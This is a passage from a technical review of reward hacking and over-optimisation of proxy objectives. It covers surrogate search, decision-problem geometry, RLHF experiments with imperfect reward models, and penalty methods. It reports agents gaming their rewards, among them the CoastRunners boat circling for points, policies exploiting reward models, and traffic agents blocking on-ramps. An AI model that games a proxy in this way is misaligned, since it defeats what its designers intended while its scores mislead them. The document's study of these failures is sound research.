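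This leads to a rough test of when search does worse than sampling. If V and W are independent and normally distributed, the share of a sampled point's high score that comes from V is the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. For the first small step of a climb, the share of the gain that comes from V is the same ratio with mean squared slopes in place of variances. An error with a small variance can still be steep, like the ripple in the opening section. For example, if V has a standard deviation of 1 and W has one of 0.5, 80% of a sampled point's high score comes from V. If W varies over distances five times shorter than V does, only 14% of the initial gain from climbing comes from V. If W varies over distances five times longer, 99% does.

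The slopes do not stay uncorrelated during a climb. At a local maximum of U they are exactly opposite, because they have to cancel.

Maxwell concluded that if the error is unrelated to V and has roughly the same size everywhere, a designer should maximise the proxy as far as possible, because the highest scores will tend to occur where both V and W are high. This does not settle Garrabrant's question, since searched points could be worse than sampled points with equal scores and still be better overall because they score higher. Maxwell added that the assumption of roughly uniform error size is important, because a learned model's errors are likely to be larger on inputs unlike its training data.

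Rare but very large errors can reverse the conclusion. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an earlier result that the effect of strong optimisation depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution. Suppose V and the error W both have a standard deviation of 1. The average V among sampled points with a given proxy score is then half that score. If one error in a thousand instead comes from a distribution ten times as wide, the average V is still 1.99 at a score of 4, but it falls to 1.56 at 6 and 0.08 at 8.

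### A small neural-network experiment

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran the kind of experiment Garrabrant had proposed. Their true objective was a neural network that took ten numbers between 0 and 1 and returned one number, with three hidden layers of ten tanh units each. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth and alike that a proxy learned them very easily. The proxy was a network of the same shape, trained on the true objective's values at 50 random points.

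They then sampled a million inputs and made a second set by moving the same inputs 50 gradient steps up the proxy. They sorted both sets into narrow bands by proxy score and compared the average true values within each band. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results. At equal proxy scores, the moved inputs had fairly consistently lower true values than the sampled ones.

The result reversed when Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen fitted the proxy to the true objective's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values. The points found by gradient search were then better on the true objective than sampled points with the same score. To check the method, they replaced the gradient search with picking the best-scoring of 100 random points. As expected, this did not change the true value at a given score, because the choice depends only on the score.

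Both results fit the argument about slopes. The proxy has 341 parameters, so fitting it to 50 values leaves its slopes between those points largely undetermined. Fitting the gradients limits the slope of the error directly. But each gradient consists of ten numbers, so the second proxy was fitted to 500 numbers and the first to only 50. Comparing the second proxy with one fitted to 500 values would have been fairer. As with the auxiliary losses in the opening section, a designer who knew the true gradients could follow them without a proxy.

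The experiment shows that the answer can go either way, depending on how one fits the proxy, but it is too small to show which answer is more common. A million inputs give a precise comparison for each pair of networks, but there were only ten pairs. The true objective came from random data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have the broad basins that real designs might have. Gradient steps can also move inputs outside the range from 0 to 1, where neither network had any training data, unless the inputs are constrained.

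Some commenters doubted that random functions were a good model. David Manheim had tried random polynomials and could not draw a useful conclusion from them. Another commenter pointed out that people usually choose a proxy because it is a step toward what they want. A factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes will sacrifice their size and strength, and random noise does not represent this kind of error.

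### Estimating slopes from values

In offline optimisation, engineers fit a surrogate to a fixed set of past designs, such as molecules, robots or circuits, and then try to improve a design by gradient ascent on the surrogate. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) warns that this search can reach regions beyond the data, where the surrogate is very uncertain. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a case in which the surrogate's predictions kept rising during gradient ascent on DNA sequences, while a gap opened between them and the scores from the simulated true objective. The final designs were still decent.

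*Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) bounds the harm from following a surrogate by the surrogate's largest gradient error, and proposes a way to reduce that error without observing any true gradients. The difference in value between two designs equals the integral of the true gradient along a path between them, so the method trains the surrogate to make the integral of its own gradient match the observed difference.

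Summing the surrogate's gradient along a path gives the difference between its predictions at the two ends, so the method in effect matches differences in value. If training used every pair of designs equally, the average squared mismatch would be twice the variance of the surrogate's error, and minimising it would amount to ordinary regression with a free constant. Any advantage must therefore come largely from the choice of pairs. Hoang and colleagues use chains of designs with increasing values, while *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues, 2025) uses each design's nearest neighbours.

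In a test on a standard four-dimensional function, Hoang and colleagues found smaller gradient errors than with ordinary regression when the test inputs came from a different distribution from the training inputs. But the test distribution was narrower and had the same centre, so the test inputs were mostly in the region where the training data were densest. The test therefore provides little evidence about searches that move away from the training data.

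Momeni and colleagues compared their surrogates with the exact gradient on a simulated network of oscillators. After 200 steps, the loss was 0.131 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.081 with one fitted to differences between neighbouring pairs, and 0.048 with the exact gradient. Fitting to these differences therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the ordinary surrogate and the exact gradient. However, their search still evaluated designs on the simulator and used the surrogate only to estimate the gradient.

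Gradient matching can lose its advantage when there is little data. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave ten methods only the worst 1% of the data on each of six tasks. Gradient matching had an average rank of 6.92, behind ordinary gradient ascent at 5.17. It did better on the two robot-design tasks but worse on all four tasks with DNA or RNA sequences. On three of those four, its score was the same to three decimal places in every run, which may mean the search never improved on its starting designs.

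Fadhel and colleagues' method, which is first trained to match gradients on artificial functions resembling the available data, had an average rank of 1.33. None of these benchmarks compares searched and sampled designs with equal surrogate scores, so they show which surrogates lead to good designs but do not answer Garrabrant's question.

### Random rewards in small decision problems

Karwowski and colleagues studied decision problems small enough to solve almost exactly. An agent chooses actions to move between states and receives a reward for each state it enters. A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. The problems included grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and problems with up to 512 states and random transitions.

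For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random and set some of the entries to zero. One was the true reward, and they made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. Two random rewards with many entries are usually almost at right angles, so the proxies ranged from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated to the true reward. For each proxy, they computed policies at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, from almost random to almost optimal for the proxy.

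They did this with two definitions of optimisation pressure, for a total of 30,400 results. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these results, but this percentage is therefore based on only about 1,520 separate draws of a problem and its rewards. It also depends on the mix of proxies and includes falls of any size.

Most falls were probably small. In another set of random problems, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of the fall to the angle between the proxy and true reward. The line gives an average fall of at most about 3% of the distance between the worst and best policies, even for a proxy at right angles to the true reward. The fall also tended to start later when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The number of states made no significant difference.

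### Why the true reward can turn

Their explanation describes each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected return is linear in this list, as in the proof about hackable rewards. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. The proxy therefore has no local maxima below its global maximum, as in Neth's example with happiness and beauty, so such maxima can't explain a fall in true reward.

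A climb that starts inside the polytope first moves straight in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises. When a face blocks this path, the climb follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

The simplest case has one state and three actions, a, b and c, so the polytope is a triangle. The proxy rewards are 1, 0.6 and −1.6, and the true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. The angle between them, measured in the plane of the triangle, is 31.6 degrees. Starting from equal probabilities, the climb moves away from c and reaches the edge with a at 54% and b at 46%. This raises the true reward from 0.53 to 0.78. Raising the proxy further requires moving probability from b to a, which lowers the true reward until it reaches 0.60, when a has all the probability.

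Each time optimisation reaches a new face of the feasible region, its path turns further from the direction of the proxy reward, so the risk that the true reward will fall grows as optimisation continues. This risk is lower when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path, but softmax policy gradient can take a very different one. In the earlier example with a best, a mediocre and a bad output, the steepest path through the triangle would raise the probability of the best output from 1% to about 42% before the bad one disappeared. Policy gradient instead made the best output rarer and stalled. The geometry explains how training can help at first and then do harm, but it does not predict where a softmax policy will stall.

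### Stopping before the turn

The same geometry leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first policy for which the next step satisfies

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector),

where the length counts only the part of the vector that lies in the directions in which policies can move. Below this threshold, at least one true reward within the angle θ would fall on the next step. If θ is a valid limit, the true reward never falls before the search stops. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also never increases during the climb, which they prove for steepest ascent, the chosen policy has the best worst-case true reward of any on the path.

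In the triangle, the proxy gains 1.98 per unit of distance in the interior and 0.28 along the edge. With θ = 31.6 degrees, the threshold is 1.04, so the rule stops optimization at the edge. But another possible true reward makes the same angle with the proxy, and stopping at the edge is a mistake under that reward.

| True rewards of a, b and c | Start | Where the rule stops | End of the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
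| 0.60, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 1.08, 0.43, 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.08 |

The rule can't tell these cases apart, so it protects against the worse one. In the experiments, it prevented every fall but often gave up a lot of true reward. These are the losses for the version of the experiment that controlled optimisation pressure with a bonus for random behaviour:

| Type of problem | Average true reward lost | Median lost |
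|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a reward-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

Even when the true reward would have fallen, stopping early was usually worthwhile only if it prevented a large fall. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs that puts the break-even point at a fall of about 21% of the distance between the worst and best policies. The rule therefore makes sense mainly for a designer who considers a fall much worse than a missed gain.

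The rule also needs a reliable value of θ. If the designer sets θ too low, the true reward may fall as far as it would without the rule. When a resource-intensive measurement of the true reward is available, Karwowski and colleagues suggest using it to improve the proxy whenever the rule would otherwise stop the search. They prove that this method eventually reaches the best policy if the estimates become accurate enough.

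### Later work on the same geometry

No one seems to have directly replicated the 19.3% figure as of late 2026. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites the polytope account as an explanation of over-optimisation but does not test it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also used small random decision problems, but with three deliberately misleading proxies, each of which gave a bonus to the three transitions that a poor policy used most. The best policies for these proxies were at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return, while the reference policy was at the 40th. Such proxies show how much harm is possible, whereas Karwowski and colleagues' random blends give some idea of how often harm occurs unintentionally.

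A designer can maximise the lowest true reward consistent with the proxy instead of stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues show that, over occupancy measures, every local maximum of this worst-case objective is global. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, using a second network to estimate occupancy. This method is guaranteed to reach only an approximately stationary point, which is a weaker result.

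Limiting the agent's abilities is another way to restrict optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under a mild condition, that a proxy can improve on the present situation however little information it contains about the true reward, if the agent is weak enough. A sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contained an astronomical amount of information. A designer can't determine the safe level of ability from the theorem.

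A proxy that looks very close to the true reward can still be dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a problem in which reaching a terminal goal gives a large reward M but commits the agent to a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for staying at an intermediate goal, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying there forever. The angle between the two reward vectors is only about 3 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues' rule depends instead on the angle within the polytope, which can be much larger when the agent can spend only a small part of its time at the terminal goal.

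## Language models trained on imperfect reward models

In a small decision problem, the experimenter writes down the true reward. No such formula exists for the quality of a language model's answers, so experiments often simulate the ground-truth reward with a reward model. The experimenter uses this model to label comparisons, trains the policy on a different reward model, the proxy, and then measures the result with the simulated ground truth.

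### A controlled test of accuracy and variance

Razin and colleagues used this method to test their theorem that a proxy with low reward variance slows training, however accurate it is. Their main policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with paired answers, and the public reward model ArmoRM supplied the ground-truth reward. They set aside 33,135 prompts to fit proxies and 8,284 to train the policy.

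ArmoRM labelled every comparison. The compared answers were either sampled from the policy itself (on-policy pairs) or taken from UltraFeedback (off-policy pairs). Razin and colleagues fitted five proxies, using on-policy pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts and off-policy pairs for the rest. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's own scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but almost erases the differences between answers to those prompts.

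Each proxy's scores were scaled to a variance of 1 over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts, so that the proxies could be compared. The reward variance in the table is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. Only this share helps training, because the policy can't affect which prompts it gets.

| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on on-policy pairs | Accuracy on off-policy pairs | Place by early gain in true reward |
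|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The last column ranks the six proxies after one epoch, which in these runs covered half of the prompts. The ranking follows from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues published, because only one order fits all of them. The proxy with an even mix of pairs came first, though it ranked only 64% of the policy's own outputs correctly. The perfectly accurate proxy came fifth. The proxy that had never seen the policy's outputs came last, though it was the most accurate of the imperfect proxies on off-policy pairs.

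The gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with off-policy accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. But these correlations come from only six proxies, and one of them was built to have perfect accuracy and little variance, which lowers the correlation with accuracy.

Three repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker support. The correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.41 in the first, 0.26 when the policy's initial training used UltraFeedback answers, and 0.39 with a different reward model as ground truth. By the same reconstruction, the perfectly accurate proxy came fifth in two repeats and third in the other. The proxy without on-policy pairs came last every time, so the most consistent result concerns accuracy on the policy's own outputs rather than variance.

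Razin and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the true reward, ArmoRM's unaltered scores. For the first couple of epochs, training on some proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. ArmoRM's reward variance was only 0.256, so about three quarters of its spread came from differences between prompts. In longer runs, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy, and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less change to the policy.

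The shrunken proxy is an extreme case because it gives almost no guidance on half of the prompts. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of prompts or the shrinking factor had little effect on the trends.

### The best reward model differs between policies

In a second set of runs, Razin and colleagues trained six policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters using four public reward models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. The table gives the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations of ArmoRM's scores for the initial policy's outputs.

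| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

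For all six policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and its own score rose the most. It was also the least accurate on the policies' outputs, and training with it raised the true reward the least for four of the policies. With Pythia-2.8B, its score rose by 0.583 and the true reward by 0.094, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's score rose by 0.288 and the true reward by 0.167. A developer who compared only the reward models' own scores would have chosen RM-Gemma-2B.

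GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest score of the four reward models on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, and it gave the largest gain for four of the six policies. Its lead for one of those four, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is within the variation between runs. RewardBench scores were therefore somewhat useful here, but choosing the reward model with the highest score would have been wrong for Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B.

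### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure itself. Each test example has a preferred output and one or more dispreferred ones. Ranking accuracy is the share of examples in which the proxy scores the preferred output above all the others. Their harm-aware accuracy also accepts an example if every dispreferred output scores below V, the average proxy reward of the policy's own outputs for that prompt:

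- ranking accuracy requires (highest dispreferred score) < (preferred score);
- harm-aware accuracy requires (highest dispreferred score) < max(preferred score, V).

Suppose the proxy gives the preferred output 0.2 and the dispreferred one 0.4. Ranking accuracy counts this as an error. If V is 0.6, harm-aware accuracy does not, because both outputs score below average and policy gradient generally lowers the probability of such outputs. If V is 0.3, both measures count an error. Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient, since it also counts no error when the proxy wrongly gives a low score to the best output available.

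For the test, they trained four language models on 13 public reward models with UltraFeedback prompts, three times per combination, for a total of 156 runs. ArmoRM was again the ground truth. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from their published results, between each measure and the gain in true reward. Regret is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest value of the measure.

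| Language model | Correlation, ranking accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ranking accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy did clearly better for the two Llama models. For OLMo it was hardly better as a predictor and led to a worse choice. For Qwen it made almost no difference, because the untuned base model's average reward was so low that dispreferred outputs rarely scored below it. Overall, the results favour the new measure only weakly. None of the correlations reaches 0.4, and with 13 reward models a rank correlation must be about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level.

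Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to examples whose outputs the policy is unlikely to produce. This did not help consistently, even though the theory treats errors on such outputs as benign.

Neither measure predicted the worst results. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of the training-set pairs correctly, sixth best of the 13. Training with it raised OLMo's true reward by 0.281, the largest gain from any of the reward models, but lowered Qwen's by 0.969 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's by 1.945. A GPT model chose the trained Llama model's answers over the original's only 0.9% of the time, compared with more than 70% for most of the other reward models.

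### Choosing a reward model by benchmark

Accuracy on a general benchmark was an even poorer guide to the gain in true reward than accuracy on the training prompts. When Shang and colleagues computed both measures on RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark, both correlated negatively with the gain. The top reward model on the RewardBench2 public leaderboard produced the second-smallest gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and for OLMo. internlm2-1_8b-reward did score low on the benchmark, at 39.0, but RM-Gemma-2B scored even lower, at 30.6, and produced the second-largest gain for the same two policies.

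*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar weakness for reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the performance of the policies trained on them. On one benchmark, the accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any correlation would be hard to detect. A stricter score, meant to exclude correct verdicts that rest on faulty reasoning, correlated above 0.92 on all three. The comparison included the paper's own reward models, so it needs repeating on others.

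A benchmark score is therefore a weak reason to prefer one good reward model to another, and it may not reveal that a particular reward model and policy fail badly together. It is better to test reward models on the prompts and outputs that training will use. Short trial runs with an independent measure of quality would also have revealed the collapse of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but they can mislead too, since some proxies initially did better than ArmoRM.

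### What a simulated ground truth cannot show

ArmoRM is also a model fitted to preferences, and it may share weaknesses with the proxies. If both overrate confident but false answers, a policy that learns to give such answers will appear to improve. The experiments can detect only the proxy errors that ArmoRM does not share, so they probably understate how much policies exploit reward models.

The choice of ground truth also affects which reward model ranks highest. In one test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM as the ground truth with a reward model from the Skywork family. The five other Skywork models then ranked first to fifth out of 13, whereas under ArmoRM they had ranked fifth to ninth. The gaps between adjacent models are smaller than the variation between runs, but one family is unlikely to take all five top places by chance.

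Replacing ArmoRM with a GPT judge also changed the ranking of the reward models. Across the 13 reward models, the rank correlation between the judge's win-rates and the gain in ArmoRM's score was 0.83 for OLMo and 0.78 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but only 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.36 for Qwen. The two measures gave different best reward models for all four language models. The judge was applied to only one run for each combination of reward model and language model, so some of the difference is noise. Even so, no accuracy measure could predict both rankings well where they differ so much.

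Simulated preferences are also more consistent than real ones. ArmoRM always gives the same answer the same score, so its comparisons contain no disagreement between raters and no cycles of preference. These experiments therefore don't reproduce the earlier examples in which disagreement or cycles made a reward model rank outputs wrongly. The falls in true reward are still informative, because a policy that ArmoRM, a Skywork model and a GPT judge all rate as worse is very likely worse.

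### Half credit for half-correct answers

Some tasks need no simulated ground truth because a program can check the answer. In their second experiment, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints. In one set, the response had to start with a verb and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. In another, it had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The true reward was 1 for meeting both constraints and 0 otherwise.

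They compared two proxies. One gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other was the true reward, which gave a point only for meeting both. When the model started out about equally good at the two constraints, both proxies tended to work well. When it started out much better at one, training on the half-point proxy could produce a model that met only the easier constraint, while training on the true reward could lead it to learn both.

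Fully correct outputs still earn the highest reward when outputs that meet only one of the two constraints get half credit. But outputs that meet only the easier constraint are much more common at first than fully correct ones, so they can stall training, as the mediocre output did in the theory of policy gradient. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. However, they selected pairs of constraints that showed representative behaviour, so we can't tell from the experiment how common the problem is.

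With the all-or-nothing reward and unequal starting rates, Qwen learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Each training step used 1,536 outputs, 96 for each of 16 prompts. If one output in 10,000 met both constraints, only 14% of steps would include any reward. Success would then depend on a few lucky samples early in training.

Unequal starting rates did not always cause a stall. With half credit, the model quickly learned both constraints in some pairs despite a large initial difference in rates. With the all-or-nothing reward, it also learned some of those pairs quickly but failed to learn others, often because it almost never met both constraints at the start. Shang and colleagues cite Yiyou Sun and colleagues, who found that in such cases, starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing worked better than using all-or-nothing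 throughout.

The better choice also depends on how much a half-correct answer is worth. If it is worth nothing, a method that succeeds completely in half of its runs is better than one that always stops after meeting the easier constraint. If it is worth half a point, both methods average about 0.5, and giving half credit is the safer method. Half credit is then the true reward, so the stall does not come from a faulty proxy.

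### Runs in which nobody measured the true objective

Developers often have only the proxy, and whatever they happen to notice, to judge a system by. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case, in which a reinforcement-learning agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

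The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI states that no boat could score as much by completing the course normally. Circling therefore earned a higher proxy score than racing, and a better optimiser would not have corrected this. Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but someone who saw only the score would have thought the agent was a superhuman racer.

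OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a problem that was harder to spot, the growing habit of the company's models of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. No failing evaluation or unusual training metric pointed to the cause. Users complained about the model's overfamiliar manner, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for a check.

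The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

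OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. The company suggests that the habit spread partly because later models trained on text produced by earlier ones. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and the habit grew again even though that model never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

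The evidence for the cause is strong but indirect, since it comes from comparing outputs and tracking rates rather than from training the same model again without the reward. OpenAI did not measure how much the habit lowered the quality of answers. A single mention of a goblin may be harmless, and the case is better evidence that a small error in a proxy can spread than that it does serious damage. It also gives no sign of a local maximum, since the reward favoured creature words and training made them more common.

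### Why a flat reward curve is ambiguous

A flat reward curve shows only that the gradient of the proxy reward is small. A higher proxy reward may exist elsewhere, and the curve contains no information about the true reward.

In the earlier example with a best, a mediocre and a bad output, the reward levelled off at 0.8 long before the policy found the best output. With small changes to that problem, almost the same curve can have three different meanings:

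| State of the search | Proxy reward where the curve flattens | Highest proxy reward available | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, because no better output exists | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stalled near the mediocre output | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Exploiting an error, because the common output is really bad | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |

A longer run could distinguish the first two cases, but only if it continued until the stall ended. Identifying the third requires some measure of the true objective, because running longer cannot change a proxy reward that is already at its maximum. A stalled run can also be exploiting an error, if a better output exists but the policy has settled on one whose proxy reward is too high.

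A training curve can also flatten because of the training schedule, since developers often lower the learning rate towards zero, which slows any search. In the half-credit experiment, the learning rate was still at about half its peak when Shang and colleagues stopped, so the schedule alone is unlikely to explain why success had levelled off. They also recorded success on each constraint separately, which let them see what the model had learned. An average reward of 0.5 could mean either that every answer met only the easier constraint or that half of the answers met both and the rest met neither.

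## Tests of changes to the search

If where training stops depends on the path it takes, changing the search should change the result even when the proxy stays the same. Few trials isolate that effect. For example, a penalty for leaving the starting policy changes the objective's maxima as well as the path towards them, so an improvement does not show that the search was stuck at a local maximum without it. Resetting the penalty's reference policy during training comes closer to changing only the path.

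### KL and chi-squared penalties

Both penalties measure how much more likely the new policy π makes its outputs than the reference policy did. They average over the outputs of π:

KL = average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

χ² = average of π(y)/π_ref(y), minus 1.

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so its penalty for making a very rare output common is small. Raising the probability of the earlier output X (proxy reward 10, true reward −5) from one in a million to 99.1% gives a KL divergence of about 13.6 and a χ² divergence of about 983,000.

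Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to limit the harm from a proxy that has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward under the reference policy. Measuring each gain over the reference in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

To see why, we can scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to π raises the remainder's average by at most √χ². Subtracting that much from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

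The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. In the example with X, r is 0.99955 and λ is 0.015. The best policy under this penalty produces X 0.075% of the time and has a true reward of about 0.995, while a KL penalty of any strength gives a true reward of at most about 0.68. But setting λ requires knowing the correlation r. A sample of reference outputs would probably miss X, just as the test comparisons would. The estimate of r would then be exactly 1, which would make λ zero and remove the penalty.

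The theorem also does not guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists, but if training finds one, its true reward must be higher than the reference policy's.

### Trials with a known true reward

In a task with many steps, a small change in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, slightly smaller insulin doses took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which also reflect the situations a policy reaches. They prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee.

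The trials covered five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards average speed, and a policy trained on it without a penalty made self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway flowed freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
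|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

A program computes the true reward in the first four tasks. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on that model because a policy could exploit it too.

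Most of the benefit came from penalising occupancy rather than from choosing χ² over KL. A KL penalty on occupancy reached −1.25 in traffic and −48.9 in insulin dosing, close to the χ² results, though χ² was clearly better in tomato watering. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy, so that test compared only χ² with KL. The gap of 0.13 between them was smaller than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs.

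Tomato watering is also the only task in which training on the penalised proxy beat training on the true reward. This could not happen if the optimiser were exact, so staying near the reference policy may have helped the search itself.

Later work casts some doubt on the explanation for these gains. The method estimates χ² with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that, in the original traffic code, this network's loss stayed near 1.4. Random guessing would give 2·ln 2 ≈ 1.39, so the network had learned almost nothing. Training the network properly lowered the true reward in traffic and tomato watering but raised it in the pandemic task.

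### Training against the worst correlated reward

The same paper's own method trains against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In standard deviations again, the gain under that reward is

r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The new formula is positive exactly when the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is positive, which is when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²). It therefore certifies no additional policies as improvements, but it guarantees at least as large a gain for those that qualify.

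The trials reused the five tasks and the same kinds of true reward. The table scales rewards so that the reference policy scores zero. The worst-case columns leave out situations that the reference policy never reached.

| Task | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
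| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

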